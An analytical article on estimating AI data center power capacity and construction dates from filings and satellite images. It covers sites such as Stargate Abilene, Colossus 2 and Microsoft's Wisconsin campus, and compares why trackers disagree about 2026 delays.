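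### Early grading and a changed plan in Wisconsin

At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, earthwork began before the village approved a site plan for more than 1.1 million square feet of buildings, according to the Wisconsin Technology Council. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the first clearing to 14 July 2023. In a 25 July entry in its *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update*, Microsoft wrote that it had permits to begin and that grading would start soon, but that the rest of the schedule depended on "subsequent permit approvals". Foundation work followed in November.

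An analyst who used the site plan approval as the start of construction would therefore have been months late. Using the company's groundbreaking would have been no more accurate, since WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project* dates it to January 2024, about six months after the first clearing.

The same WPR article reports that in January 2025 Microsoft paused work on two areas next to the first phase: a 115-acre site to the west, where it had started construction, and 791 acres further northwest, where it had started earthwork. Microsoft said it was reviewing the project's scope and recent changes in technology. It later restarted preliminary work and then paused again, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again*. Its agreement with the village allowed it to wait until July 2030 to start a second phase, so the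 agreement was almost no help in predicting when construction would resume.

Microsoft confirmed the pause publicly, so satellite images were more useful for finding out which plan it followed afterwards. According to Microsoft's project log, work on the western site would resume on 1 November 2025. The village board approved site plans for 15 more buildings on 26 January 2026 (WPR, 2026). *Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data centers to equal 40 Walmart Supercenters* (Torres, 2026) gives their total area as 8.7 million square feet. By 15 May, according to Epoch AI, crews had replaced the original design's grading with grading for a new nine-building design.

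Epoch AI's projection of 2,263 MW of IT power includes those nine buildings, at about 170 MW each. If they are among the 15 that the village approved, and the other six are the same size, counting every approved building would give about 3,280 MW, 45% more than Epoch AI's projection. Microsoft may well build the other six eventually, but the approval alone doesn't show when.

Epoch AI's forecast that Building 2 will open in February 2027 may still be too early. The forecast relies partly on Microsoft's statement that its first phase was on track, but Building 2 probably belongs to the second phase, which Microsoft expects to complete in early 2028. Building 2 was still getting its steel frame in January 2026, and by March Microsoft was finishing the interiors of its first-phase buildings. Building 2 could open before the rest of the second phase, but the statement about the first phase is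 poor evidence that it will.

### Requests for grid power in Texas

Grid connection requests can overstate future construction far more than site plans do. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that requests in ERCOT's queue in Texas totaled more than 410 GW in April 2026, compared with a record peak demand of about 85 GW.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of these projects disappear before they reach the expensive steps. Developers often announce projects based on preliminary power estimates, without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires proof that the developer controls the site, a study fee of at least $100,000, and terms that allow the site's power to be cut in some circumstances. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative requests slowed after the law introduced these requirements. They consider a project much more likely to be real if it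 has a signed connection agreement, equipment on order or a building going up.

This is a convincing explanation of why the total is so high, but the first filters leave a lot of doubtful capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as "phantom" demand. Removing those requests from the 410 GW total leaves about 99 GW, which is still more than the state's record peak and 11 times the 8.9 GW that ERCOT had approved to switch on by June. The study fee is also tiny compared with the cost of a large project, which Epoch AI estimates at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Proof of site control and equipment orders are probably better filters, but the orders are rarely public.

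The ratio of approved to requested power, about 2%, doesn't give the share of requests that will succeed. Many requests are for later years, and a serious project that applied in April could not have had power by June. To measure the success rate, an analyst would need to follow all the requests from one year until each project opened or the developer withdrew it.

Planned grid load can overstate a site's operating capacity even when construction is well advanced. Epoch AI notes that MISO, the grid operator for much of the US Midwest, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. The one building Epoch AI counts as operating has 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 to 520 MW of facility power, which is about a third of the planned load.

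For a site that generates its own power, the important filing may concern a gas pipeline. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, still needs gas under the new plan. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the pipeline through federal and state records:

- The pipeline contract, from September 2025, gave a start date of 15 August 2026.
- The pipeline company applied for fast-track federal approval on 29 January 2026.
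- New Mexico refused permission to cross state land on 20 March.
- Federal regulators opened a full review on 15 May, which made the August date infeasible.

Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast of the campus's first power to 2029, but Oracle said on 10 June that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. The main reason to doubt Oracle's date does not appear in the building or air permits.

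## Several kinds of evidence on one site, and forecasts checked against outcomes

Filings show what a company plans and satellite images show what it has built, so an estimate is more reliable when both support it. Many filings and images are available for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe is the developer of its eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

Epoch AI's six sources put the campus's facility power at between 139 and 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

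That is almost certainly not an average. Six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW would average at least 147.5 MW, even if five of them were 139. Epoch AI must have trusted some sources more than others.

Its methodology describes the six only by type. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from its cooling and chip models. Public figures allow four similar calculations:

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building (MW) |
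|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 | 147 |
| IT power reported by Crusoe | 103 × 1.4 | 144 |
| Planned power of the campus | 1,200 ÷ 8 | 150 |
| Two substations | (200 + 1,000) ÷ 8 | 150 |

The chip count comes from a Crusoe disclosure cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Lockwood, who compiles public figures on the project, gives the count as "up to" 50,000 and also reports the 1.2 GW plan. The first calculation reproduces Epoch AI's 147 MW, so Epoch AI probably based that figure on the chip count, which it trusts more than its cooling model.

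The four results are close together, but they aren't independent. The first two both assume a peak PUE of 1.4. The last two may be the same fact reported twice, because a campus's planned power is often just what its substations can supply.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Oracle executive said on 10 September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75% of the total. That implies 824 MW for the whole campus. If the 824 MW is IT power and the planned 1.2 GW is facility power, the peak PUE is 1,200 ÷ 824, or 1.46, so the earlier assumption of 1.4 looks about right.

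Epoch AI then lowered its estimate of IT power from about 105 to 103 MW per building, a change of 2%. This supports the original estimate, but the test was not demanding because Crusoe had already reported 103 MW. Both companies were probably quoting the design capacity, and neither has published a meter reading.

Some agreement is coincidental. Cleanview lists about 1,180 MW of gas turbines, including up to 29 from GE Vernova, which gives an apparent match of 147.5 MW for each of the eight buildings. But Epoch AI saw only ten turbines in September 2025, five in place and five under construction, and described the power plant as complete the following March. At about 35 MW each, ten turbines would supply roughly 350 MW. Cleanview's total probably includes turbines that Crusoe had ordered but not installed at Abilene.

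### When averaging helps

Averaging reduces errors that differ between estimates, but it can't reduce an error they share. Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and 120 MW of facility power, so its true peak PUE is 1.2. One analyst counts the cooling units and estimates 105 MW of IT power. Another counts the chips and estimates 95 MW. Both assume a peak PUE of 1.4:

- The cooling estimate of facility power is 105 × 1.4 = 147 MW.
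- The chip estimate is 95 × 1.4 = 133 MW.
- The average is 140 MW, which is 17% too high.

Averaging the two estimates cancels the errors in IT power exactly but leaves the full error in peak PUE. Because the estimates differ by only about 10%, an analyst might also be too confident in the average.

More generally, suppose each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation *s* and a shared error with standard deviation *t*. The average of *n* estimates has a standard deviation of √(*s*²/*n* + *t*²). If *s* and *t* are both 10%, the standard deviation is 14.1% for one estimate, 12.2% for the average of two, and 10.8% for the average of six. Averaging more estimates can't bring it below 10%, because they all share the same error *t*. If the 14.1% errors were entirely independent, averaging six estimates would reduce the standard deviation to 5.8%.

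A source that doesn't use the shared assumption is therefore more useful than several that do. At Abilene, comparing the 1.2 GW plan with Oracle's 824 MW figure tests the assumed peak PUE directly, which another chip count could not do.

Averaging is also wrong when one of the numbers is a limit. A substation's rating is the most power it can supply, so its average with an estimate of the power the computers need has no clear meaning.

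### Dating the Abilene buildings

Combining sources also led Epoch AI to revise its date for Building 2. It at first thought that Buildings 1 and 2 were both running by 26 September 2025, but now dates Building 2 to 24 December, 89 days later. A state filing gave 24 December as the expected completion date for the data halls. Building 2 looked less finished than Building 1 in September, but equally finished in an image from 15 January.

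The same thing happened with the next pair of buildings. An early version of Epoch AI's post on Stargate listed four buildings as operational in spring 2026. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, the capacity of only two buildings, and the version of Epoch AI's post updated the next day lists 0.3 GW for the campus. Oracle had little reason to understate its progress, so its statement is strong evidence that the other two buildings weren't ready.

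Epoch AI dates the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May and of Buildings 5 and 6 to 10 September, the day of Oracle's call. An image from late July showed fit-out still under way in Buildings 5 and 6, so they probably opened in the six weeks before the call.

Epoch AI extrapolated the 1 November date for Buildings 7 and 8 from Building 3's construction. In March, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 took seven months to open from that stage, and added seven months to the March date. But it now dates Building 3's opening to 23 May, almost eight months after the September image. That interval would move Building 8's date to 18 November.

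Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the database, lists Abilene's rise to 824 MW on 1 November as "Buildout progress". The latest satellite image of the campus was from July, and the entry appeared only because the estimated date had arrived. The log lists the earlier rise to 618 MW, which Oracle had confirmed, under "Revisions". The increase with better evidence is therefore not the one labelled as progress, so anyone using the log to measure construction should check the evidence behind each entry.

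### Colossus 2 and the gigawatt claim

xAI, now SpaceXAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in Memphis in February 2025, next to an existing building. By September, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, were already calling it the first gigawatt data center in the world.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, announced that the company's Colossus 2 data center had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI disputed this, saying the site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW by May.

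The site had far too little cooling to support the claim. At 1,200 watts per chip plus the usual overheads, 550,000 chips need about 1,150 MW of IT power. The cooling model could plausibly be off by a factor of two at most, and even then the site would have had only 700 MW of cooling.

A better source appeared later in the year. SpaceX filed an S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, and it gave chip counts and "compute power" for each phase of Colossus 2. Epoch AI interprets compute power as the power of the servers alone, so it multiplies by 1.14 to include network equipment and other IT load:

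| Date assigned by Epoch AI | Chips added | Total server power (MW) | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 | 239 |
| 6 April 2026 | 110,000 | 430 | 490 |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 | At least 830 | 946 |

Nvidia's specifications support the interpretation. By those specifications, 110,000 chips need about 202 MW of server power or 230 MW of IT power, and the filing's 210 MW is closer to the server figure. That figure also shows that "110,000 GB200 processors" means single chips rather than two-chip modules, because 110,000 modules would need about 400 MW for the servers.

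These figures imply that only 239 MW of IT power was running in January. That is below the 350 MW of cooling, which should be an upper limit, so Musk's announcement was even further from the truth than the cooling figure suggested.

### How independent the June checks were

For June, Epoch AI compared three figures: at least 830 MW of server power from the filing, about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment, and about 900 MW of IT power from the gas turbines. Server power and IT power aren't directly comparable, so the table converts the figures to the same measures and gives facility power for a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

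| Evidence | As published (MW) | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | 830, servers only | 946 | 1,135–1,324 |
| Gas turbines | 900, IT power | 900 | 1,080–1,260 |
| Cooling equipment | 850, IT power | 850 | 1,020–1,190 |

In the same units, the filing's figure is the highest instead of the lowest, and the spread grows from 8% to 11%. The three figures still agree closely, and all support the conclusion that Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW of facility power. The 946 MW in Epoch AI's August update is the filing's 830 MW multiplied by 1.14, so it isn't a separate measurement.

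The filing and the images are largely independent. The company's chip count doesn't depend on a formula for cooling units, and the cooling and turbine estimates are based on different equipment and conversions. A securities filing is also more credible than a post on social media because a false number in a filing can have legal consequences.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the filing described the last 400 MW as the "next phase of expansion", so Epoch AI took the size of the expansion from a plan and used the images to judge that it had happened. Second, cooling units and turbines show how many chips the site could run, not how many xAI had installed, so both would look the same if the chips arrived late.

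Epoch AI may also have known the filing's number when it made the other two estimates. An analyst has to decide how fast the fans can turn and how many turbines are spares, and it's easy to stop adjusting these assumptions once the result looks right. Recording the cooling estimate before reading the filing would make the comparison a much better test.

The cooling estimate was about 10% below the filing in June, and Epoch AI's projection for February 2027 has a similar gap, with 1,531 MW of IT power but only about 1,390 MW of cooling. Epoch AI suggests that mobile coolers could supply the rest. The model may instead underestimate the capacity of the cooling equipment by about a tenth, which would be well within its usual error.

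In its latest ranking, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, up from 946 MW in early November. That increase makes it the largest operating site, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

### The five-site forecast

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026 and gave a month for each. Its site pages now use IT power, so checking the forecast requires converting between the two measures. The table uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, 1.4 for Abilene and both values for the others.

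| Site | Forecast | 1 GW of facility power, on current estimates | Slip (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | Up to 4 |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Not in the current projection | None can be given |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | January to July 2027, forecast | 8–14 |
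| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | November 2026, estimated | 4 |

Three of the five therefore passed 1 GW in 2026, if the estimate for Abilene is right. None was early.

The delay at New Carlisle, Indiana, was probably real. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 626 MW of IT power in December 2025, or about 750 MW of facility power. A February image showed unfinished generators at Buildings 12 to 16. Those buildings brought the site to 910 MW of IT power, or 1,092 MW of facility power, on 23 March. That date is inferred from how long earlier buildings took, because Amazon's design has no visible cooling equipment to count.

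Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also reports that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, based on Cleanview's own satellite analysis. It describes this as five times Stargate's capacity at the time, but that ratio seems to compare New Carlisle's facility power with Abilene's IT power. Using Epoch AI's facility figures for both sites, the ratio is about 3.8.

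Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis ranks New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI has it reaching 1 GW first. The two claims may not conflict, because a site can reach 1 GW first without being the largest.

Colossus 2 was late too. Its 490 MW of IT power in April corresponded to at most 690 MW of facility power, well short of the forecast for February. However, Epoch AI's revised forecast in January may have been right. The site passed 1 GW between 6 April and 15 June. If capacity grew steadily, it reached that level between 10 and 29 May, depending on the peak PUE.

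The forecast for Fayetteville, Georgia, missed mostly because the estimate of the site's capacity changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 636 MW of IT power for the four buildings and projects no further growth. That is 763 to 890 MW of facility power, so by Epoch AI's count the site is complete but under 1 GW. Construction also ran late, with Buildings 3 and 4 opening in June instead of March. Two more buildings are under construction on the same campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. If Microsoft takes them and each is as large as the existing ones, the site will pass 1 GW.

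Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, had both problems. Meta assembled it from ordinary data centers, rented buildings and weatherproof tents full of servers. *Map & projects*, an online map that copies Epoch AI's figures, showed 631 MW of IT power there in about June 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 368 MW for May and 471 MW for 31 August. Epoch AI's earlier figure apparently included buildings that weren't yet running.

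The August figure relies on infrared drone video. The roof vents were bright on four of six tents (67%), and turbines with 138.8 MW of the adjacent gas plant's 200 MW capacity (69%) were running. The match is encouraging because one percentage comes from the load and the other from the supply, but with only six tents, a rough match by chance isn't very unlikely.

The other tents did not yet have power. In early September, a second gas plant had all its turbines installed but none running. Epoch AI's latest ranking lists Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power, the amount it had forecast for 30 November, when it expected both plants to be fully operational. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 811 to 946 MW of facility power, still below 1 GW. The next building would take the site past 1 GW in January 2027 if the PUE is 1.4, but at 1.2 that would take two more buildings and not happen until July.

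Abilene's delay in reaching 1 GW is almost entirely due to late construction. Epoch AI also lowered its estimate of power per building slightly, from 147 to 144 MW, but the campus needs seven buildings to pass 1 GW at either figure, and six were ready in September.

Total capacity is a fairer test of the forecast than the number of sites that passed the threshold. All five sites were forecast to have at least 1 GW each by the end of July 2026, or at least 5 GW in total. Current estimates put the total at 4.0 to 4.4 GW, a shortfall of at least 12–20%. Epoch AI also predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's latest estimate for the site is 1.475 million, the highest of any data center.

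The errors all run in the same direction, so tracking more sites wouldn't have cancelled them. A forecaster could add about four months, the median slip, to similar forecasts, but that correction would be based on only five sites. Several of the forecasts probably relied on developers' own optimistic schedules. Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2, for example, matched xAI's projection of a 12-month build.

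Confusing the two measures of power would make the forecasts look much less accurate. New Carlisle didn't reach 1 GW of IT power until 19 October, and Colossus 2 was still below that level in early November. Someone who compared the 2025 forecast with today's site pages without converting between the measures would find delays of about nine months at both sites.

### From clearing to one gigawatt

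Epoch AI's original range of 1 to 3.6 years from construction start to 1 GW of facility power depended partly on forecasts. The current site pages give longer times:

| Site | Construction start | First operation | Start to first operation (months) | Start to 1 GW (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 8 | Up to 16 |
| New Carlisle | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 | 16 | 25 |
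| Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 16 | 29, estimated |
| Prometheus | 14 April 2022 | 20 September 2025 | 41 | 57–63, forecast |

The fastest build took up to 1.3 years instead of 1.0, and Prometheus is on course to take about five years. xAI started Colossus 2 with an existing building, so its build time isn't a good guide to how fast a company can build on empty land.

Errors in the start date hardly matter here. Cleanview dates the first clearing at Abilene to June 2024 and Epoch AI dates it to 31 May, a difference of at most one month out of 29.

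The end date is much less certain. At Colossus 2, if the crossing was equally likely on any day of the 70-day gap, the end date has a standard deviation of 20 days. Even if the start date had a standard deviation of seven days, the combined standard deviation would be only √(20² + 7²), or 21 days, so better images from the start of construction would barely improve the estimate.

The end date is also likely to be late. Epoch AI notes that a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time new evidence shows it has passed 1 GW, so the measured times are probably slightly too long.

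An error in estimated power can shift the end date by much more than a gap between images can. New Carlisle's 1,092 MW in March was 9% above the 1 GW threshold. If the true figure was 9% lower, the site didn't pass 1 GW until the next two buildings opened in October, seven months later. An error of that size would be ordinary for Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. At Abilene, the highest of the six estimates, 190 MW per building, would put the site past 1 GW in September with six buildings, while the lowest, 139 MW, would require all eight.

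At Prometheus, the choice of starting event matters more than any of these errors. GlobeSt reports that the site began as a conventional data center in 2017 and that Meta changed the plan in 2025. Reaching 1 GW takes about ten years counted from 2017, about five from the first clearing Epoch AI recorded, in 2022, and 20 to 25 months from June 2025, when crews began clearing land for the northern tents. The last figure is the most consistent with the other sites, but it leaves out the time spent on the older buildings, which supply much of the gigawatt.

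## National counts: why trackers disagree about delays

A tracker calculates a national total from site estimates by listing each project's capacity and opening date, then adding up the capacity that opens by a given day. Errors in the site estimates carry over into the total. The total can also be wrong because the list omits sites, counts some twice, or includes projects that will never be built.

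Trackers define a project differently. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* counts more than 2,600 projects at about 680 locations, or nearly four per location. SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update*, for example, treats two neighbouring 30 MW Microsoft buildings in Aldie, Virginia, as separate projects. Epoch AI usually treats a whole campus as one site. Data Center Richness explains that SemiAnalysis's rankings sometimes count several campuses linked by fast networks as one "AI supercomputer".

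Whether a tracker counts buildings or campuses doesn't change the total capacity, but it can greatly change the share of projects that are late. Suppose a campus has ten buildings due this year and the owner finishes one. A tracker that counts buildings reports that 90% are late, while one that records only when the campus first opened reports no delay.

Double counting often starts with developers. Goldman Sachs analysts, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, say developers frequently apply in several regions at once and go ahead only with the best site. If a developer wants one 300 MW data center and applies in three places, a list of applications shows 900 MW. When the developer drops two applications, the list shows 600 MW of cancellations, even though the developer still builds everything it wanted. The queue for grid connections in Texas has the same problem.

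Estimates can also assign a phased project's full capacity to the year its first phase is due. Cloudburst announced 1.2 GW for its campus near San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that put all 1.2 GW in 2026. If the first phase is late, those estimates will show 1.2 GW of delayed capacity instead of 50 MW.

Finally, a tracker of AI data centers has to decide which buildings are for AI. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch removed five ordinary data centers and a tent from its count for Meta's Prometheus site in April 2026, after advice from an industry expert. This cut the site's projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

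### Sightline Climate: up to half of the year's capacity

The 2026 dispute began with a forecast from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy and infrastructure. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) counted 777 data centers above 50 MW announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. In February, about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the year's capacity could be late.

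Those numbers don't fit together well. If 30–50% of the capacity is late, 8 to 11 GW opens on time. At least 3 GW would have to go from no visible construction in February to operation by December, although Wang gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. At those build times, all 11 GW without visible construction would be late, or 69% of the total. Either the forecast was too optimistic or the 5 GW count left out a lot of construction.

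The forecast relied partly on the previous year's record. Wang writes that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed and that another 10% of projects moved their dates without much notice. Latitude Media instead describes the 26% as a share of 110 projects. The share of capacity delayed would differ from the share of projects delayed if late projects were larger or smaller than average.

Some delays are also easier to find than others. Wang told Latitude Media that the developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, while Amazon, Meta and others don't share their timelines. A count of known delays will therefore miss more delays at companies that keep their timelines private.

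The claim changed as it spread. Wang's figures were all global, but according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a Bloomberg article of 1 April gave a US version, with 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Other outlets then reported that half of US data centers had been cancelled or delayed. TechSpot presented the 30–50% as a US figure that included cancellations. Sightline had recorded only nine cancelled projects in February. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that Wang expected 2026 to beat 2025's record of nearly 6 GW.

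The 5 GW figure was also soon out of date. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, still described the 5 GW as "currently under construction" in late July, five months after Wang published the figure. By then Sightline had changed its name to Currence.

### SynMax: nearly 40% of US projects

In April the Financial Times reported SynMax's finding that nearly 40% of US data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware) says major projects for companies including Microsoft and OpenAI would miss their dates by more than three months. SynMax compared construction progress shown in satellite images with opening dates from IIR Energy, according to *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

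One example was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Vantage Data Centers is building for Oracle and OpenAI. By early April, crews had cleared land for six buildings and started one. SynMax estimated that the first building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, or at the end of 2027 if it took as long as similar projects. Images of a 1.2 GW campus in Milam County, Texas, also showed only one building under construction.

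OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the developer at Milam, said their sites were on schedule. Whether the images contradict them depends on what was due. Tom's Hardware says the whole Shackelford campus was due in the second half of 2026, but Wallstreetcn says Vantage promised only the first building by then. If Wallstreetcn is right, a December opening would still be on time. The images showed that Vantage would need to build unusually fast, but they didn't show that it had missed its date.

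Whether a building counts as delayed also depends on the source of its due date. According to a SynMax report on Abilene, IIR gives 31 July 2025 as the start date for the first two buildings, while Crusoe gives 30 September. Epoch AI dates the second building's opening to 24 December, which is 146 days after IIR's date and 85 days after Crusoe's. A tracker that counts only delays of more than three months would therefore include the building if it used IIR's date but not if it used Crusoe's.

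SynMax can misread images in either direction, making a project look further along or further behind than it is. It had classed the two Microsoft buildings in Aldie as completed until a drone flight in December 2025 showed crews still working on them. In a later report, SynMax corrected its statement that a 40 MW site near Glasgow had no visible clearing, because its own archive showed that crews had cleared the land in January 2026.

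### SemiAnalysis: the forecast hardly moved

In a June reply for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline's list contained too many speculative projects and that its count of construction was several times too low. Over the previous six months, their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that hyperscalers and others rent.

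The three firms were measuring different things:

| | Sightline Climate | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | World | United States | North America |
| Projects included | Announced since 2024, above 50 MW | Projects in IIR's list, often single buildings | Projects it considers likely |
| Due date | Date the developer announced | Date in IIR's list or in a company's earnings guidance | Its own forecast |
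| What counts as a delay | Not open by the end of the year | Construction too far behind for the due date | A change in its own forecast |

SynMax's definition comes from its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), published two months after the Financial Times article, so the April figure may have used a slightly different definition.

The choice of cut-off can change whether a project counts as late. A data center due in January 2026 that opens in November is ten months late but still counts towards the 2026 total. One due in December 2026 that opens a month late misses that total. A three-month threshold would class the first project as late and the second as on time.

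SemiAnalysis and Sightline could both be right. Suppose developers announce 100 projects of equal capacity for 2026. SemiAnalysis considers 50 of them speculative and forecasts them for 2028, but expects the other 50 on time. If that happens, half of the announced capacity is late, yet SemiAnalysis's forecast doesn't change.

The two firms agree on more than their argument suggests. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that almost all the capacity Sightline flagged was at an early stage, often from inexperienced developers. Wang also told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. The SemiAnalysis reply gives good reason to doubt that half of the expected supply had disappeared, but it doesn't refute the claim that half of the announced supply would be late.

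A stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. The total can stay the same while one site is delayed and another is added, or it can be wrong by the same amount for six months. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite as a success their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. But in June they could compare that prediction only with CoreWeave's guidance, not with the outcome.

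### Delays visible in images: Nebius and Denton

SemiAnalysis's best evidence comes from individual sites, where an image can show that a company can no longer meet its delivery date. At the Nebius campus in Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned in March 2025 to deliver the first 50 MW building in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers extended the schedule to six months. In September an executive said the full building was about to be delivered, but images from that month show crews installing chillers for only 25 MW, too few to run the building at full power.

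The images were less reliable evidence of what was running, since SynMax later used a thermal drone and found the building cold. Nebius told the Financial Times in April that it had delivered every batch on schedule. Nebius may have meant that it had handed over the space, which doesn't require the computers to be on.

Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, which it was converting for CoreWeave, shows how a delay can build up over several announcements:

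- In its results for the third quarter of 2024, Core Scientific planned to begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by the end of June 2025.
- A quarter later, it expected to deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025. It mentioned permitting problems, and it had to redesign the site because of changes to Nvidia's GB200 servers.
- In its report for the second quarter of 2025, it blamed weather and construction for further delays.
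- On 29 October 2025, a satellite image showed several buildings with no chillers.

Core Scientific had two months left to install and test the cooling in several buildings and then bring the computers into service. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss the date, and say they warned clients before CoreWeave's next earnings report.

Both delayed sites had customers, buildings and crews at work, so neither project was speculative. Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the third case that Knuhtsen and colleagues examine closely, also had a customer and financing but lacked permits and a gas pipeline.

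### Who was nearer

The published estimates of US capacity due in 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Source | Due in 2026 (GW) | Under way (GW) | Share under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, as reported by Bloomberg | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Goldman Sachs, using data from the tracker Aterio | 13.6 | Not given | – |
| SynMax, mid-2026 | 21 | About 19, land cleared | 90% |
| Jefferies | 24 | 12 | 50% |

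The Register reported the Jefferies figures, which come from a research note by the investment bank. SynMax's share is so high partly because it counts a project as under way once crews have cleared the land. Its estimate is also several months newer than Sightline's.

Sightline's 5 GW was almost certainly too low. Four of the largest US sites had added about half of that by early December, on Epoch AI's estimates of IT power:

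| Site | End of 2025 (MW) | Latest (MW) | Added (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 239 | 1,246 | 1,007 |
| Abilene | 206 | 618 | 412 |
| New Carlisle | 626 | 1,037 | 411 |
| Fayetteville | 318 | 636 | 318 |

The starting figure for Fayetteville assumes its four buildings are equal, and the Abilene figure includes only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed. Together the sites added 2,148 MW of IT power, or 2.6 to 3.0 GW of facility power. If Sightline measured facility power, its count leaves only 2.0 to 2.4 GW for all other US projects combined that were under construction and due that year. This supports SemiAnalysis's criticism, although it doesn't confirm that the count was off "by multiples".

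SemiAnalysis's total of 21 GW for 2026 looks too high. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* takes that figure from a chart in the SemiAnalysis article and says IIR has the same one. SynMax subtracts about 2 GW at sites where no land had been cleared, and several more GW that would have to open earlier than its model predicts.

According to the Goldman Sachs analysts, US data centers added 8.5 GW in 2025 and 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026. Reaching 21 GW for 2026 would take another 6.3 GW in each remaining quarter, nearly three times the first-quarter pace. Reaching SynMax's range would take 3.9 to 4.6 GW a quarter, about double the first-quarter pace. Goldman's data may cover fewer sites, so the comparison is rough, but it favours SynMax's lower range.

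Goldman's own forecast is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the 13.6 GW for 2026 already accounts for delays. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that 50–60% of capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. The American Public Power Association calls the 13.6 GW "scheduled", but it also gives a delay-adjusted figure of 11.5 GW for the last three quarters. Adding the first quarter's 2.2 GW makes 13.7 GW, so the 13.6 GW may already include the adjustment. If it doesn't, and 60% of the remaining 11.4 GW opens on time, the year's total would be only about 9 GW. Both 13.6 GW and 9 GW are well below 21 GW.

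SynMax's account also has problems. It says it has made the same forecast since January, but in its January article it said only that 2026 would fall at least 4 GW short of a 22.6 GW target, which would allow a total of up to 18.6 GW. It also says projects already under construction are on schedule, but in April it warned that the first building at Shackelford, which was under construction by SynMax's own definition, could slip to the end of 2027.

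Other recent evidence suggests that delays aren't confined to speculative projects. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threatened even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies. Abilene is running about four months behind Epoch AI's forecast. Even so, construction is at a record level, according to August figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*).

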